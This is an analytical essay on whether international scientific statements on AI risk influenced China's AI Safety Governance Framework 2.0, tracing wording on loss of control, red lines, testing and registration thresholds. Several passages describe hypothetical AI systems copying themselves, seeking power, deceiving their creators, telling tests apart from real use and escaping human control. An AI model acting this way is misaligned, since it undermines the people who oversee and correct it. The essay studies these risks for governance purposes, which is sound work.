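# Traces of the international scientific consensus on AI risk in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

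## The documents compared and how a trace can be recognised

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is a set of official guidelines on the risks of artificial intelligence and how to reduce them. TC260, a standards committee, published the first version in September 2024, the second in September 2025 and the third in September 2026. The second version, Framework 2.0, drew attention abroad because it covers dangers that China's binding AI rules had mostly not addressed. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan and Singer (2025) point to its passages on weapons knowledge in AI models and on AI systems that escape human control. They write that until then, control over politically sensitive content had been the main reason for China's binding AI rules.

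The dangers described in Framework 2.0 clearly overlap with those that scientists from China and other countries had been describing in joint documents since 2023. Scientists presented a list of proposed limits on AI to senior officials in Beijing in March 2024, which is one way the ideas could have travelled. Direct borrowing is much harder to show, because some of the same concerns were already in Framework 1.0, which came out before the first full edition of the largest international assessment, and European rules used the same vocabulary by 2025. Framework 2.0 cannot bind AI developers in China by itself. Any legal force has to come from standards and regulations that adopt its ideas.

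### The international documents

The International AI Safety Report has the widest official backing. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in Britain, started it, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the latest in February 2026. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had full discretion over the content of *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts contributed, and a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, gave technical feedback. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, were senior advisers.

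The report is not a statement of Chinese policy, and it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. It makes no specific policy recommendations, but a regulator could adopt its definitions, evidence and descriptions of what careful developers do.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. They list capability evaluation, which tests models for dangerous abilities, among the main practices of risk management. However, they note that results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, and that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real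 use. In keeping with their remit, they make no recommendations for the period after release, but they describe incident reporting as a way to gather evidence. They also warn that people can run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, outside any monitored environment.

All of that wording appeared five months after Framework 2.0, too late to have influenced it. The January 2025 edition could have done so. It also dealt with loss of control, and its scope was wider, covering bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues, in turn, cite Framework 2.0 in the risk management chapter of the 2026 edition.

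The Singapore Consensus is narrower and leaves policy research out of its scope. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to agree on which technical problems in AI safety most needed research. A planning committee of eight (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) drafted the text and revised it after comments from the participants. Two of the eight, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang, work at Tsinghua. Other contributors came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and from Western companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All of them spoke for themselves, not their employers. The conference organisers call the text a living document in SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The July 2026 update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety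 Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), states that it is "not a policy document".

Song and colleagues divide the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and control. They place loss of control under assessment, as a risk that researchers need better ways to estimate. Testing for dangerous capabilities also falls under assessment, and they say it should establish whether a system has crossed a risk threshold that demands a specific response. Their example is a model that can give malicious users substantial help with cyberattacks. They place monitoring after deployment under "control", which they use in the engineering sense of watching a system at work and intervening when it strays, often in a feedback loop. They extend control from single systems to the whole population of AI systems in use, and to making society more resilient.

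The 2026 edition gives a fuller account of loss of control. It distinguishes cases where people passively hand over control from cases where AI systems actively undermine it, and adds that people might also release highly autonomous systems on purpose. The edition came out ten months after Framework 2.0 and two months before Framework 3.0, so it could have influenced only Framework 3.0.

The bluntest documents come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four: Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. No government commissioned the resulting statements, and they carry no authority beyond the standing of the people who signed them. In exchange, the signatories could say what they thought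 ought to happen. At Beijing in March 2024 they proposed five red lines, things that no AI system should be able to do or should do. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* and a report on the meeting by the technology news site Silicon UK give their substance:

1. Autonomous replication or improvement: an AI system must not be capable of making copies of itself, or of upgrading itself, unless people have expressly approved the step and help to carry it out. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as copying.
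2. Power seeking: no AI system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
3. Help with weapons: no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
4. Cyberattacks: no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
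5. Deception: no AI system should be able to mislead its creators about how likely it is to cross one of the other lines.

The scientists called the list non-exhaustive and intended to add to it. None of the five headings uses the phrase "loss of control", but self-copying, power seeking and deception would make control hard to keep or recover. Applying the list also requires evaluating models' capabilities, because nobody can know whether a model can copy itself without testing it.

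At Venice, the IDAIS scientists wrote in their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that frontier developers, the companies building the most advanced models, must demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross lines such as those set at the Beijing meeting. They asked experts and safety authorities to set up incident reporting and contingency plans. They also envisaged an international body that could eventually enforce the scheme, for instance by making market access depend on compliance. By putting the burden of proof on developers, the statement goes much further than the Safety Report or the Singapore Consensus.

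### The Chinese bodies and Framework 2.0

Three Chinese organisations contributed to Framework 2.0. Sheehan and Singer describe the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes many of China's technical standards for AI. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, normally handles network security incidents. Sheehan and Singer place both TC260 and CNCERT under the CAC.

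*China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, published by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, contains an English version of the CAC's release notice. According to the notice, CNCERT organised AI institutions, research institutes and companies to draft the text under the CAC's guidance, and the result is a "technical document" of TC260 (the notice uses the committee's older name). In Geopolitechs' interpretation, the CAC has been in no hurry to write more binding law after issuing rules on generative AI, and instead keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates of the framework.

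The label "technical document" matters because Chinese rules on AI differ in legal force. Laws, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes, rank highest. Administrative regulations, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issues, rank second. Departmental regulations from ministries and agencies, such as the CAC's 2023 rules on generative AI services, rank third. Standards rank below these. Companies must comply with a mandatory national standard (GB). A recommended national standard (GB/T) is legally voluntary, though a regulation or a contract can make it compulsory. Practice guides and technical documents rank lowest, and TC260 can issue them itself without the approval procedure for a national standard.

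Like Framework 1.0, Framework 2.0 belongs on that lowest rung, so a developer can ignore it without breaking any rule. In *China*, an overview of the first version, the lawyer Dehao Zhang described Framework 1.0 as a general risk assessment and guidance for the parties involved with AI, rather than a mandatory law or regulation or a national standard.

Although the Framework is only guidance, Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn it into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States will with its own guidance, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework. In January 2025, four months after Framework 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after Framework 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency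 Preparedness in China* (2025) cites Chinese scholarship on this habit of starting with soft law and making it binding later, and treats it as a way TC260's frameworks might eventually become mandatory standards.

Framework 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025 at the main forum of China's annual cybersecurity week in Kunming (Jiang, 2025, *New AI safety governance framework unveiled*). The CAC attached the text in Chinese and English to its notice. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that keeps a standardisation expert in China, outlines the structure. The document opens with principles of governance and then classifies nearly thirty risks. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as flawed algorithms or data. Application risks come from the way people use it. Derivative risks are the wider effects of mass adoption on areas such as jobs,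 energy and education.

Technical countermeasures follow, and Sheehan and Singer see the pairing of particular risks with particular countermeasures as the core of the document. A further part sets out governance measures for the state and industry to use, including laws, ethics reviews, supply chain security and a system for assessing AI safety. The safety guidelines come next, arranged by life-cycle stage, from research and development through deployment and operation to use. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures in them. Framework 1.0 arranged its guidelines by the type of party addressed, such as developers or users. Framework 2.0 also introduces a scheme that grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to how intelligent a system is, where it operates and at what scale. A new appendix lists principles for trustworthy AI, starting with human control.

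SESEC and Geopolitechs disagree about whether derivative risks are a new class in Framework 2.0. SESEC says Framework 2.0 added them to an original two classes, while Geopolitechs says all three were present in 2024. The difference is partly one of headings, since Framework 1.0 already covered ethical and social effects but put them under application risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that Framework 3.0 keeps the three classes and also contains a separate scheme for managing the risks of AI agents, systems that act on their own.

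### What counts as a trace

A trace here is a feature of a Chinese policy text that the international scientific documents explain better than other sources do. Comparing these explanations is harder than finding words that two texts share, and shared words alone are weak evidence of a trace.

The same words can have different meanings in different documents. Framework 2.0 warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to weapons, in the official English that Sheehan and Singer quote. A word search would count this as a match with the Safety Report, but the phrase is about weapons knowledge that extremists might obtain, not an AI system acting against human wishes, which Framework 2.0 covers elsewhere. In the Singapore Consensus, "control" means monitoring and intervention. The CAC's notice refers to a "controllable" AI ecosystem, a word broad enough to cover all three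 meanings. Official translators may also choose an English term because foreign readers know it, so any argument from wording has to hold for the Chinese text as well.

An idea that Framework 2.0 shares with the international scientific documents may have come from elsewhere, because many documents contained the same ideas by 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies always to assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A Chinese drafter could have found the first two there. The international scientific documents are also compilations. The Singapore Consensus draws on the International AI Safety Report and a dozen or so other research agendas, including ones from the UK's AI safety institute, OpenAI,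 Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An idea that appears in both the Singapore Consensus and Framework 2.0 may have reached each of them separately from these sources. Or the Chinese drafters may have looked at the same new models as the scientists and drawn the same conclusions.

A feature of Framework 2.0 is evidence of influence only if it would be much more likely to appear if the drafters had used the scientists' documents than if they had not. A bare mention of loss of control was likely either way in September 2025, so it is very weak evidence. A peculiar definition, or an unusual threshold with no counterpart elsewhere, would be much stronger evidence. Nobody can estimate these probabilities exactly, but comparing them explains why the tests below deserve unequal weight.

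An explicit citation would be the strongest evidence of influence. The CAC's notice names two antecedents, both Chinese: Framework 1.0 and the Global AI Governance Initiative, a 2023 government statement that Framework 1.0 was meant to implement. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) also names the initiative in its introduction. A Chinese expert came closer to acknowledging foreign sources when he said in the state-owned newspaper China Daily that Framework 2.0 brought the country further into line with international norms. But the concepts he mentioned, "trustworthy AI" and "AI for good", were slogans that governments and United Nations bodies had used for years, so they do not point to the scientists as a source. The lack of a citation is still weak evidence against influence, because policy documents of this kind often borrow without saying so.

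Distinctive wording is the next strongest evidence, and it can count against a trace as well as for one. Western texts usually speak of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Framework 2.0 lists "nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". It omits radiological weapons and adds missiles, which the third IDAIS red line does not mention either, so the phrase was probably not copied from either source. A shared concept without shared wording is weaker evidence, but it is stronger when several uncommon elements appear together, such as a dangerous capability, a threshold set in advance and a required response once a model reaches it.

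Timing can rule an explanation out but cannot prove one. The order of events was as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | First IDAIS meeting, Oxford |
| March 2024 | IDAIS red lines, Beijing |
| September 2024 | IDAIS meeting in Venice; Framework 1.0 |
| January 2025 | International AI Safety Report, first full edition |
| April 2025 | Conference that produced the Singapore Consensus |
| July 2025 | IDAIS meeting, Shanghai |
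| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 |
| February 2026 | International AI Safety Report, second edition |
| July 2026 | Singapore Consensus, second edition |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 |

The January 2025 report cannot be the source of anything that was already in Framework 1.0. According to Geopolitechs, Framework 1.0 already included access to nuclear and biochemical weapons knowledge and, as an extreme case, AI that develops self-awareness beyond human control. The Beijing red lines are six months older than Framework 1.0, so they remain a possible source. The Shanghai meeting of 22 to 25 July 2025 ended only about seven weeks before Framework 2.0 appeared, so it is unlikely to have changed more than a late draft.

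Ideas that appear in a document without a citation most likely reached it through personal contact. The best-documented contact took place in Beijing in March 2024. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an announcement on the website of the Berkeley research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the scientists spent the second day with senior Chinese officials and company heads and presented the red lines, and that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". FAR.AI was close to the event and had reason to report a warm reception. Even so, the meeting shows that officials had heard the proposals eighteen months before Framework 2.0, though not that any of them worked on the text.

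Shared institutions are weaker evidence than shared people. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements of Framework 2.0, and staff of both companies contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. But both companies are very large, and the Singapore text is later than the framework. A named scientist who signed an international statement and then helped draft the framework would be much stronger evidence.

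Last, a passage does not count as a trace if a Chinese text explains it as well as the international ones do. For example, *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng 翁, 2025) is an article by Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, the Communist Party's academy for officials. It starts from "bottom-line thinking", the practice of preparing for the worst case, and takes a "Chernobyl accident" in AI as the disaster to avoid. It then arrives at safety thresholds, worst-case scenarios and built-in redundancy. The journal received it in April 2025, early enough to have informed Framework 2.0. A reader who knew only the Singapore Consensus might assume that thresholds in a Chinese policy text had a foreign origin, although a Party scholar had reached them through the Party's own vocabulary. Excluding such passages will miss some real influence, since Chinese authors also read the foreign literature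 and may pass its ideas on in Chinese terms.

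## Framework 1.0 of September 2024: what was there before the International AI Safety Report

TC260 released Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024, four months before the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), so it serves as a baseline for judging that edition's influence. But Framework 1.0 may itself reflect foreign influence, because by the summer of 2024 its drafters could have read the Bletchley Declaration, the IDAIS red lines and an interim version of the Safety Report.

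### The passages on severe risks

The official English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) devotes one sentence to AI escaping human control. It comes last among the risks, in a group headed "ethical risks", after items on discrimination and on changing views of employment and fertility. The sentence describes a future risk of AI "autonomously acquiring external resources", copying itself, becoming self-aware, "seeking for external power, and attempting to seize control from humans". The framework does not define loss of control or explain how any of this might happen. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control and gives two conditions for it. AI systems would need abilities well beyond those they had at the time, and they would have to use those abilities to undermine control, whether by design or through a technical fault.

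Framework 1.0 uses the phrase "loss of control" in a passage about finance, energy, traffic and similar sectors, where it means that a system breaks down after improper use or an outside attack. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by the Tsinghua University security centre CISS, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. In general use, according to the paper, the term can mean that a thing stops working as intended or that people can no longer control it.

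The weapons passage is more concrete. TC260 warns that AI could greatly lower the skill that non-experts need to design, make, obtain or use "nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons and missiles". The same item covers cyber weapons that find and exploit software flaws automatically. As countermeasures, TC260 recommends that developers keep sensitive data on these weapons out of their training data, and that the industry get better at tracing how customers ultimately use AI systems, so that nobody uses them to make weapons of mass destruction. The mention of missiles, which sets Framework 2.0 apart from Western lists, was already in TC260's text a year earlier.

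A table at the end of Framework 1.0 pairs every risk with its countermeasures. For uncontrollable AI, it lists only one technical measure: AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, should have emergency management and control measures. This could help a power company whose system fails, but it would do little about a model that had copied itself to someone else's servers. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, made a similar criticism when the framework came out. In its newsletter *AI Safety in China #17*, it credited TC260 with substantial treatment of frontier risks but found that the technical measures largely lacked provisions aimed at them.

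TC260 asks developers to run regular safety evaluations. They should set the aims and scope beforehand, combine manual and automated methods, use sandboxes (isolated test environments) and write detailed reports. The test data should cover all kinds of application scenarios. TC260 does not tell developers to look for any particular dangerous ability, and it sets no result that would stop a release. It does ask the state to register AI systems in certain industries and systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", and to require safety protection throughout their life cycle. It gives no figure for the threshold.

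The provisions on monitoring look like ordinary cybersecurity practice. Service providers should track risks in real time and promptly report incidents and vulnerabilities to the authorities. TC260 also wants a national system for sharing threat information, with emergency plans and drills. Users in key sectors should keep AI under human authorisation and control and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

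### Government texts of 2021 to 2023

TC260 presents Framework 1.0 as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative. President Xi Jinping announced the initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting on China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Five days later, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, asked for it to be circulated to the General Assembly in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*.

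The wording of Framework 1.0 supports its claim to implement the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Initiative calls for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", agile governance and "tiered and category-based management". All three recur in Framework 1.0 in the same or almost the same words, as do the complaint about unilateral coercive measures in the AI supply chain and the support for an AI institution within the United Nations. The ideas of grading AI systems and testing them by risk level thus have a Chinese source, which explains the wording of Framework 1.0 better than any foreign document does.

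The initiative also asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", which was already an old demand in China. The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) uses nearly the same words and adds a right to terminate an AI system's operations at any time. It also makes controllability one of six basic ethical requirements, which may be why TC260 later put uncontrollable AI among the ethical risks. TC260 published practice guidelines on the ethical risks of AI in 2021, and SESEC expected them to help keep AI "safe and controllable". Zhang Jun stressed human control again at the Security Council in July 2023, in *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, and all of these statements predate the Bletchley summit.

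The initiative calls for people to stay in control of AI, but it does not describe AI taking control away from them, copying itself or pursuing power. It calls for action against misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals without mentioning weapons of mass destruction, and it sets no threshold for registration. It therefore does not explain why Framework 1.0 includes these points.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) covers the same subjects as Framework 1.0 but accounts for little of its detail. China was among the countries represented at the summit in November 2023, where the governments acknowledged "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They gave developers of unusually powerful AI a particular responsibility for safety testing,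 and encouraged plans to measure and monitor harmful capabilities. TC260 wrote its testing guidelines for all developers, without a stricter set for the most advanced models. Framework 1.0 also covers nuclear and chemical weapons, self-replication and power seeking, none of which appear in the declaration. The declaration may have made such subjects respectable for a Chinese committee, but it could not have been the source of the framework's sentence on uncontrollable AI.

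### How close the red lines come

The five IDAIS red lines of March 2024 match Framework 1.0 much more closely, though unevenly. Power seeking is the best match, since TC260 lists both seeking power and acquiring outside resources. Self-copying also appears in both texts. However, IDAIS paired it with self-improvement and made human approval the test of what is acceptable, and TC260 included neither point.

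The concern about weapons is the same, but TC260 singled out non-experts, covered acquisition and use as well as design, and left out the treaties the scientists had cited. The cyberattack passages differ more. TC260 mentions automatic attacks, the subject of the red line, but most of its examples are of people using AI to crack passwords, write malicious code or send phishing emails.

Framework 1.0 does not cover the subject of the fifth red line, AI that hides its own dangers from the people in charge of it. It uses the words "deceptive interactions" once, in a list of things that can cause data leaks, and a separate passage deals with users who cannot tell that they are talking to an AI.

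The two documents also differ in kind: the red lines are prohibitions, while Framework 1.0 is a catalogue of risks with advice attached.

The most specific resemblance is outside the five lines. In the same statement, the scientists called for immediate domestic registration of AI models and training runs above "certain compute or capability thresholds". IDAIS (2023) records that they had already recommended mandatory registration above a capability threshold at their first meeting. TC260's threshold of "computing and reasoning capacities" has the same two parts, computing power and ability. But TC260 could also have drawn on the American executive order on AI of October 2023 or the European Union's AI Act, in force from August 2024, which both attached reporting duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Registration was also familiar in China, where providers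 of generative AI services to the public already had to file with the regulator.

### A warning from eleven days before the red lines

A stronger reason not to treat the red lines as the origin of these ideas is an earlier TC260 document. On 29 February 2024, eleven days before the scientists in Beijing adopted their statement, the committee published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document on chatbots and similar services. In the general provisions, the committee told service providers to watch for long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify". It also asked them to pay attention to the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. These provisions cover most of what the red lines cover, including deception, and only power seeking is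 missing altogether.

The general provisions of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, published on 11 October 2023, do not include the clause, so the committee added it in the following four and a half months. The clause was marginal. The ChinaTalk newsletter's guide to the final document, *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, calls political censorship the standard's bottom line and treats the clause as an addition to the 31 risks covered by the testing.

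The table sets out which of the dated texts contain which elements.

| Element | Initiative, Oct. 2023 | Bletchley, Nov. 2023 | TC260 requirements, Feb. 2024 | IDAIS, March 2024 | Framework 1.0, Sept. 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI copying itself | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI improving or modifying itself | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| AI seeking power | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| AI becoming self-aware | no | no | no | no | yes |
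| AI deceiving people | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Weapons | no | biotechnology risks only | biological, chemical | weapons of mass destruction | nuclear, biological, chemical, missiles |
| Cyberattacks | no | cybersecurity risks in general | malware | autonomous attacks | yes |
| Registration above a threshold | no | no | no | yes | yes |

TC260's list of drafters does not show who put the clause in. It names several dozen individuals and their organisations, among them CNCERT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University, Alibaba Cloud and the start-up Zhipu AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* identifies four Chinese participants in the scientists' discussions in Beijing: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Huang Tiejun and HongJiang Zhang. None of them is on TC260's list. Colleagues at Tsinghua may well have talked to one another, but the lists do not show whether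 they did. The official English text of Framework 1.0 names no drafters.

The drafters could also have drawn on research papers. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024), Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier AI over the previous six months. Some of this work tested language models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". Both terms have a counterpart in TC260's sentence on uncontrollable AI, but the red lines do not include self-awareness, so the research literature fits that sentence slightly better than the consensus statement does. This literature is hardly an independent Chinese source, since Chinese and Western researchers in the field read and cite one another, but a drafter who used it would not have needed any joint declaration.

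### The interim report and other routes

The interim version of the Safety Report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), appeared in May 2024, early enough for TC260 to use it in Framework 1.0. The report has sections on loss of control, cyber offence and "dual use science risks". Several of its 75 contributors had Chinese ties. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the advisory panel that governments had nominated, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were already senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI belonged to the writing group.

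Signs that TC260 used the interim report are hard to find. The report classed loss of control as a malfunction and weapons-related science as malicious use, while TC260 put them under ethical risks and "real-world risks" respectively. The report also stressed that researchers disagree about how likely a loss of control is, and TC260 left that disagreement out. Both texts deal with privacy, copyright and unequal access to AI, but these were common topics by 2024. The interim report came three months after TC260 first warned about self-replicating AI and biological weapons.

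The scientists' concerns were also reaching Chinese institutions in other ways. In July 2024 the state news agency Xinhua ran an article on AI agents that might deceive people, subvert safety measures and escape human control. According to *AI Safety in China #17*, the article referred to a paper in *Science* by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the American and British AI safety institutes, gives further examples. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, discussed humans losing control of AI in a November 2023 paper, and in July 2024 it prominently cited Hinton's fear of AI "taking over". Gao Wen, the director of a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen, co-wrote an article on the security risks of artificial general intelligence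 as early as 2021.

The full Safety Report therefore cannot explain why TC260's framework first included AI that seizes control, copies itself or helps with weapons, and the return of those subjects in Framework 2.0 is not in itself evidence of the report's influence. The red lines did not introduce TC260 to self-replication, deception or biological and chemical weapons either, but they could still have contributed something between February and September 2024. Power seeking and registration above a threshold are missing from the February document but appear in the scientists' March statement and in Framework 1.0, and senior officials had heard the scientists present the red lines in between. However, TC260 dropped deception, which it had included in February and which the scientists had made a separate red line. A committee working from their list would probably have kept it. According to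 *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the May 2024 first draft of a national standard based on the February document contained no long-term risks, so TC260 may have dropped deception simply because it had not settled how much of this material to include. The red lines may have had some influence on Framework 1.0, but the evidence is modest. Any influence of the full Safety Report has to be in what TC260 added or reworded after January 2025.

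## Loss of human control in Framework 2.0

TC260 devoted one sentence of Framework 1.0 to AI escaping human control. A year later, in Framework 2.0, the committee extended that sentence, made preventing loss of control a principle of governance, put human control first in a new appendix and recommended several countermeasures. Most of the new wording is closer to Chinese texts than to the first full International AI Safety Report, which came out between the two versions and which the drafters could have used for all of these additions. The framework's description of the danger includes almost nothing from the report on how people might lose control or how likely that is.

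### What TC260 added and what it kept

Framework 1.0 had four principles of governance. In Framework 2.0, TC260 added a fifth, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控), which Tsinghua CISS reproduces in its glossary of AI risk terms. Under this principle, TC260 calls for basic norms of trustworthy AI that cover technical protection, value alignment and cooperative governance. It also calls for strict precautions against any loss of control that threatens human survival and development, and requires that AI always remain under human control.

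The last demand repeats the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative almost word for word. The reference to human survival goes further than the initiative did. Scientists at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024 had written of catastrophic and even existential risks, but by 2025 many other people had done the same, including the heads of several Western AI companies. The reference is therefore weak evidence that the scientific consensus influenced the framework.

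"Value alignment" (价值对齐) looks like a more specific borrowing. Chinese researchers took the term from English, where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. In China it can also mean getting a model to respect officially approved values, and a developer could read the new principle in either sense. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank under the industry ministry, published a report comparing Chinese and foreign safety tests. According to issue 24 of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT found that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

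The description of the danger has changed less than the principle might suggest. Framework 1.0 already included everything from AI acquiring outside resources to AI competing with humans for control. TC260 added only the opening, which does not rule out a sudden "leap" (跃迁) in AI's level of intelligence. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, also notes this change.

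The drafters probably included the leap because the previous year's models had surprised them and they wanted to allow for a bigger surprise later. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that they described recent breakthroughs as "beyond expectation" in the preface to Framework 2.0, giving powerful reasoning models and lightweight open-source models as examples. They used the same expression for the future leap. The leap might instead echo a common fear among AI scientists that a system able to improve itself would become more capable at an accelerating rate. But the passage does not mention self-improvement, although the scientists had made it part of their first red line and TC260 itself had warned about self-modifying AI in February 2024.

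The English version of the passage is more definite about cause than the Chinese, which lists the events in order, separated by commas, with no word for cause. In the English version published by Tsinghua CISS, the leap comes first, "enabling" AI to acquire resources, copy itself and develop self-awareness, and this "could drive" it to seek power. The headings also differ. The Chinese heading puts "self-awareness" in quotation marks and refers to AI breaking away from human control (脱离人类控制). The English heading drops the quotation marks and uses the phrase "loss of human control", so anyone comparing only the English texts would find a match with the scientists' term that is not in the original.

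The new appendix, "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI", starts with human control. Sheehan and Singer quote it as calling on developers to build a human control system into the critical stages of AI systems so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". In Framework 1.0, TC260 had asked for human authorisation and control mainly from users in key sectors, while the appendix applies the principle to AI systems in general.

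The countermeasures are a mixed group. Sheehan and Singer draw attention to "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control", which TC260 recommends for extreme situations. Tsinghua CISS collects several others from Framework 2.0:

- guardrails, meaning rules and filtering models that check what goes into a large model and what comes out of it
- early identification of risks, continuous monitoring and emergency response, so that loss-of-control incidents do not happen or do not spread
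- regular tests by developers to judge whether a model might create a risk of loss of control
- tighter management of how customers finally use AI, especially around nuclear, biological, chemical and missile technology

The guardrails are standard in commercial chatbots and would be better at catching a forbidden answer than at catching a model acting on its own plan. The tests are more significant, because TC260 had asked only for general safety evaluations in Framework 1.0. The English version is again stronger than the Chinese. It states that developers "will be required" to test, while the Chinese describes developers testing at regular intervals and contains no word for a requirement.

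The table separates what TC260 carried over from what it added.

| Provision in Framework 2.0 | In Framework 1.0? | Close earlier counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Principle of preventing loss of control | No | Human control in the 2021 ethical norms and the 2023 initiative |
| Sudden leap in intelligence | No | None close; the preface to Framework 2.0 has similar wording |
| AI gains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power, competes for control | Yes | Framework 1.0 |
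| Humans keep the final decision | Partly, for users in key sectors | The 2021 ethical norms |
| Circuit breakers and one-click control | Only emergency measures in key sectors | The right to terminate an AI system, in the 2021 ethical norms |
| Regular tests for loss-of-control risk | Only general safety tests | IDAIS statements, International AI Safety Report, Singapore Consensus |

Only the last row points mainly to the scientists' influence, but companies such as OpenAI and Google were already running such tests and publishing results.

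### The meanings of shikong

The new principle uses the Chinese word *shikong* (失控), from *shi*, to lose, and *kong*, control. Chinese speakers also use it for a skidding car, a fire or a person in a rage. The term has no established Chinese definition for AI, so Li Qiang, a military law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, starts from the meaning of control in an entry for the Tsinghua CISS glossary. Li defines control as the ability to assess something clearly and accurately and correct its course, and *shikong* as anything short of that.

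Li distinguishes between a system misbehaving and people losing command over it, and either can happen without the other. A trading program with a bad formula misbehaves even though its operators can still unplug it, and a system that its operators can no longer stop might, for a time, do exactly what they hoped. Li's own definition of loss of control for AI covers both cases. It applies when an AI system cannot run according to the goals people intended, or when people cannot effectively supervise its operation and intervene in it.

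That is easier to meet than the definition in the International AI Safety Report, under which people have no clear way to regain control. A malfunctioning customer service agent would count as a loss of control under Li's first condition. Li also suggests borrowing two tests from international law for whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" means organising, coordinating or planning the group's actions as well as supporting it. "Effective control" means directly ordering the particular act. By the second test, people would arguably lack control of many ordinary AI agents, because the agents choose their own steps.

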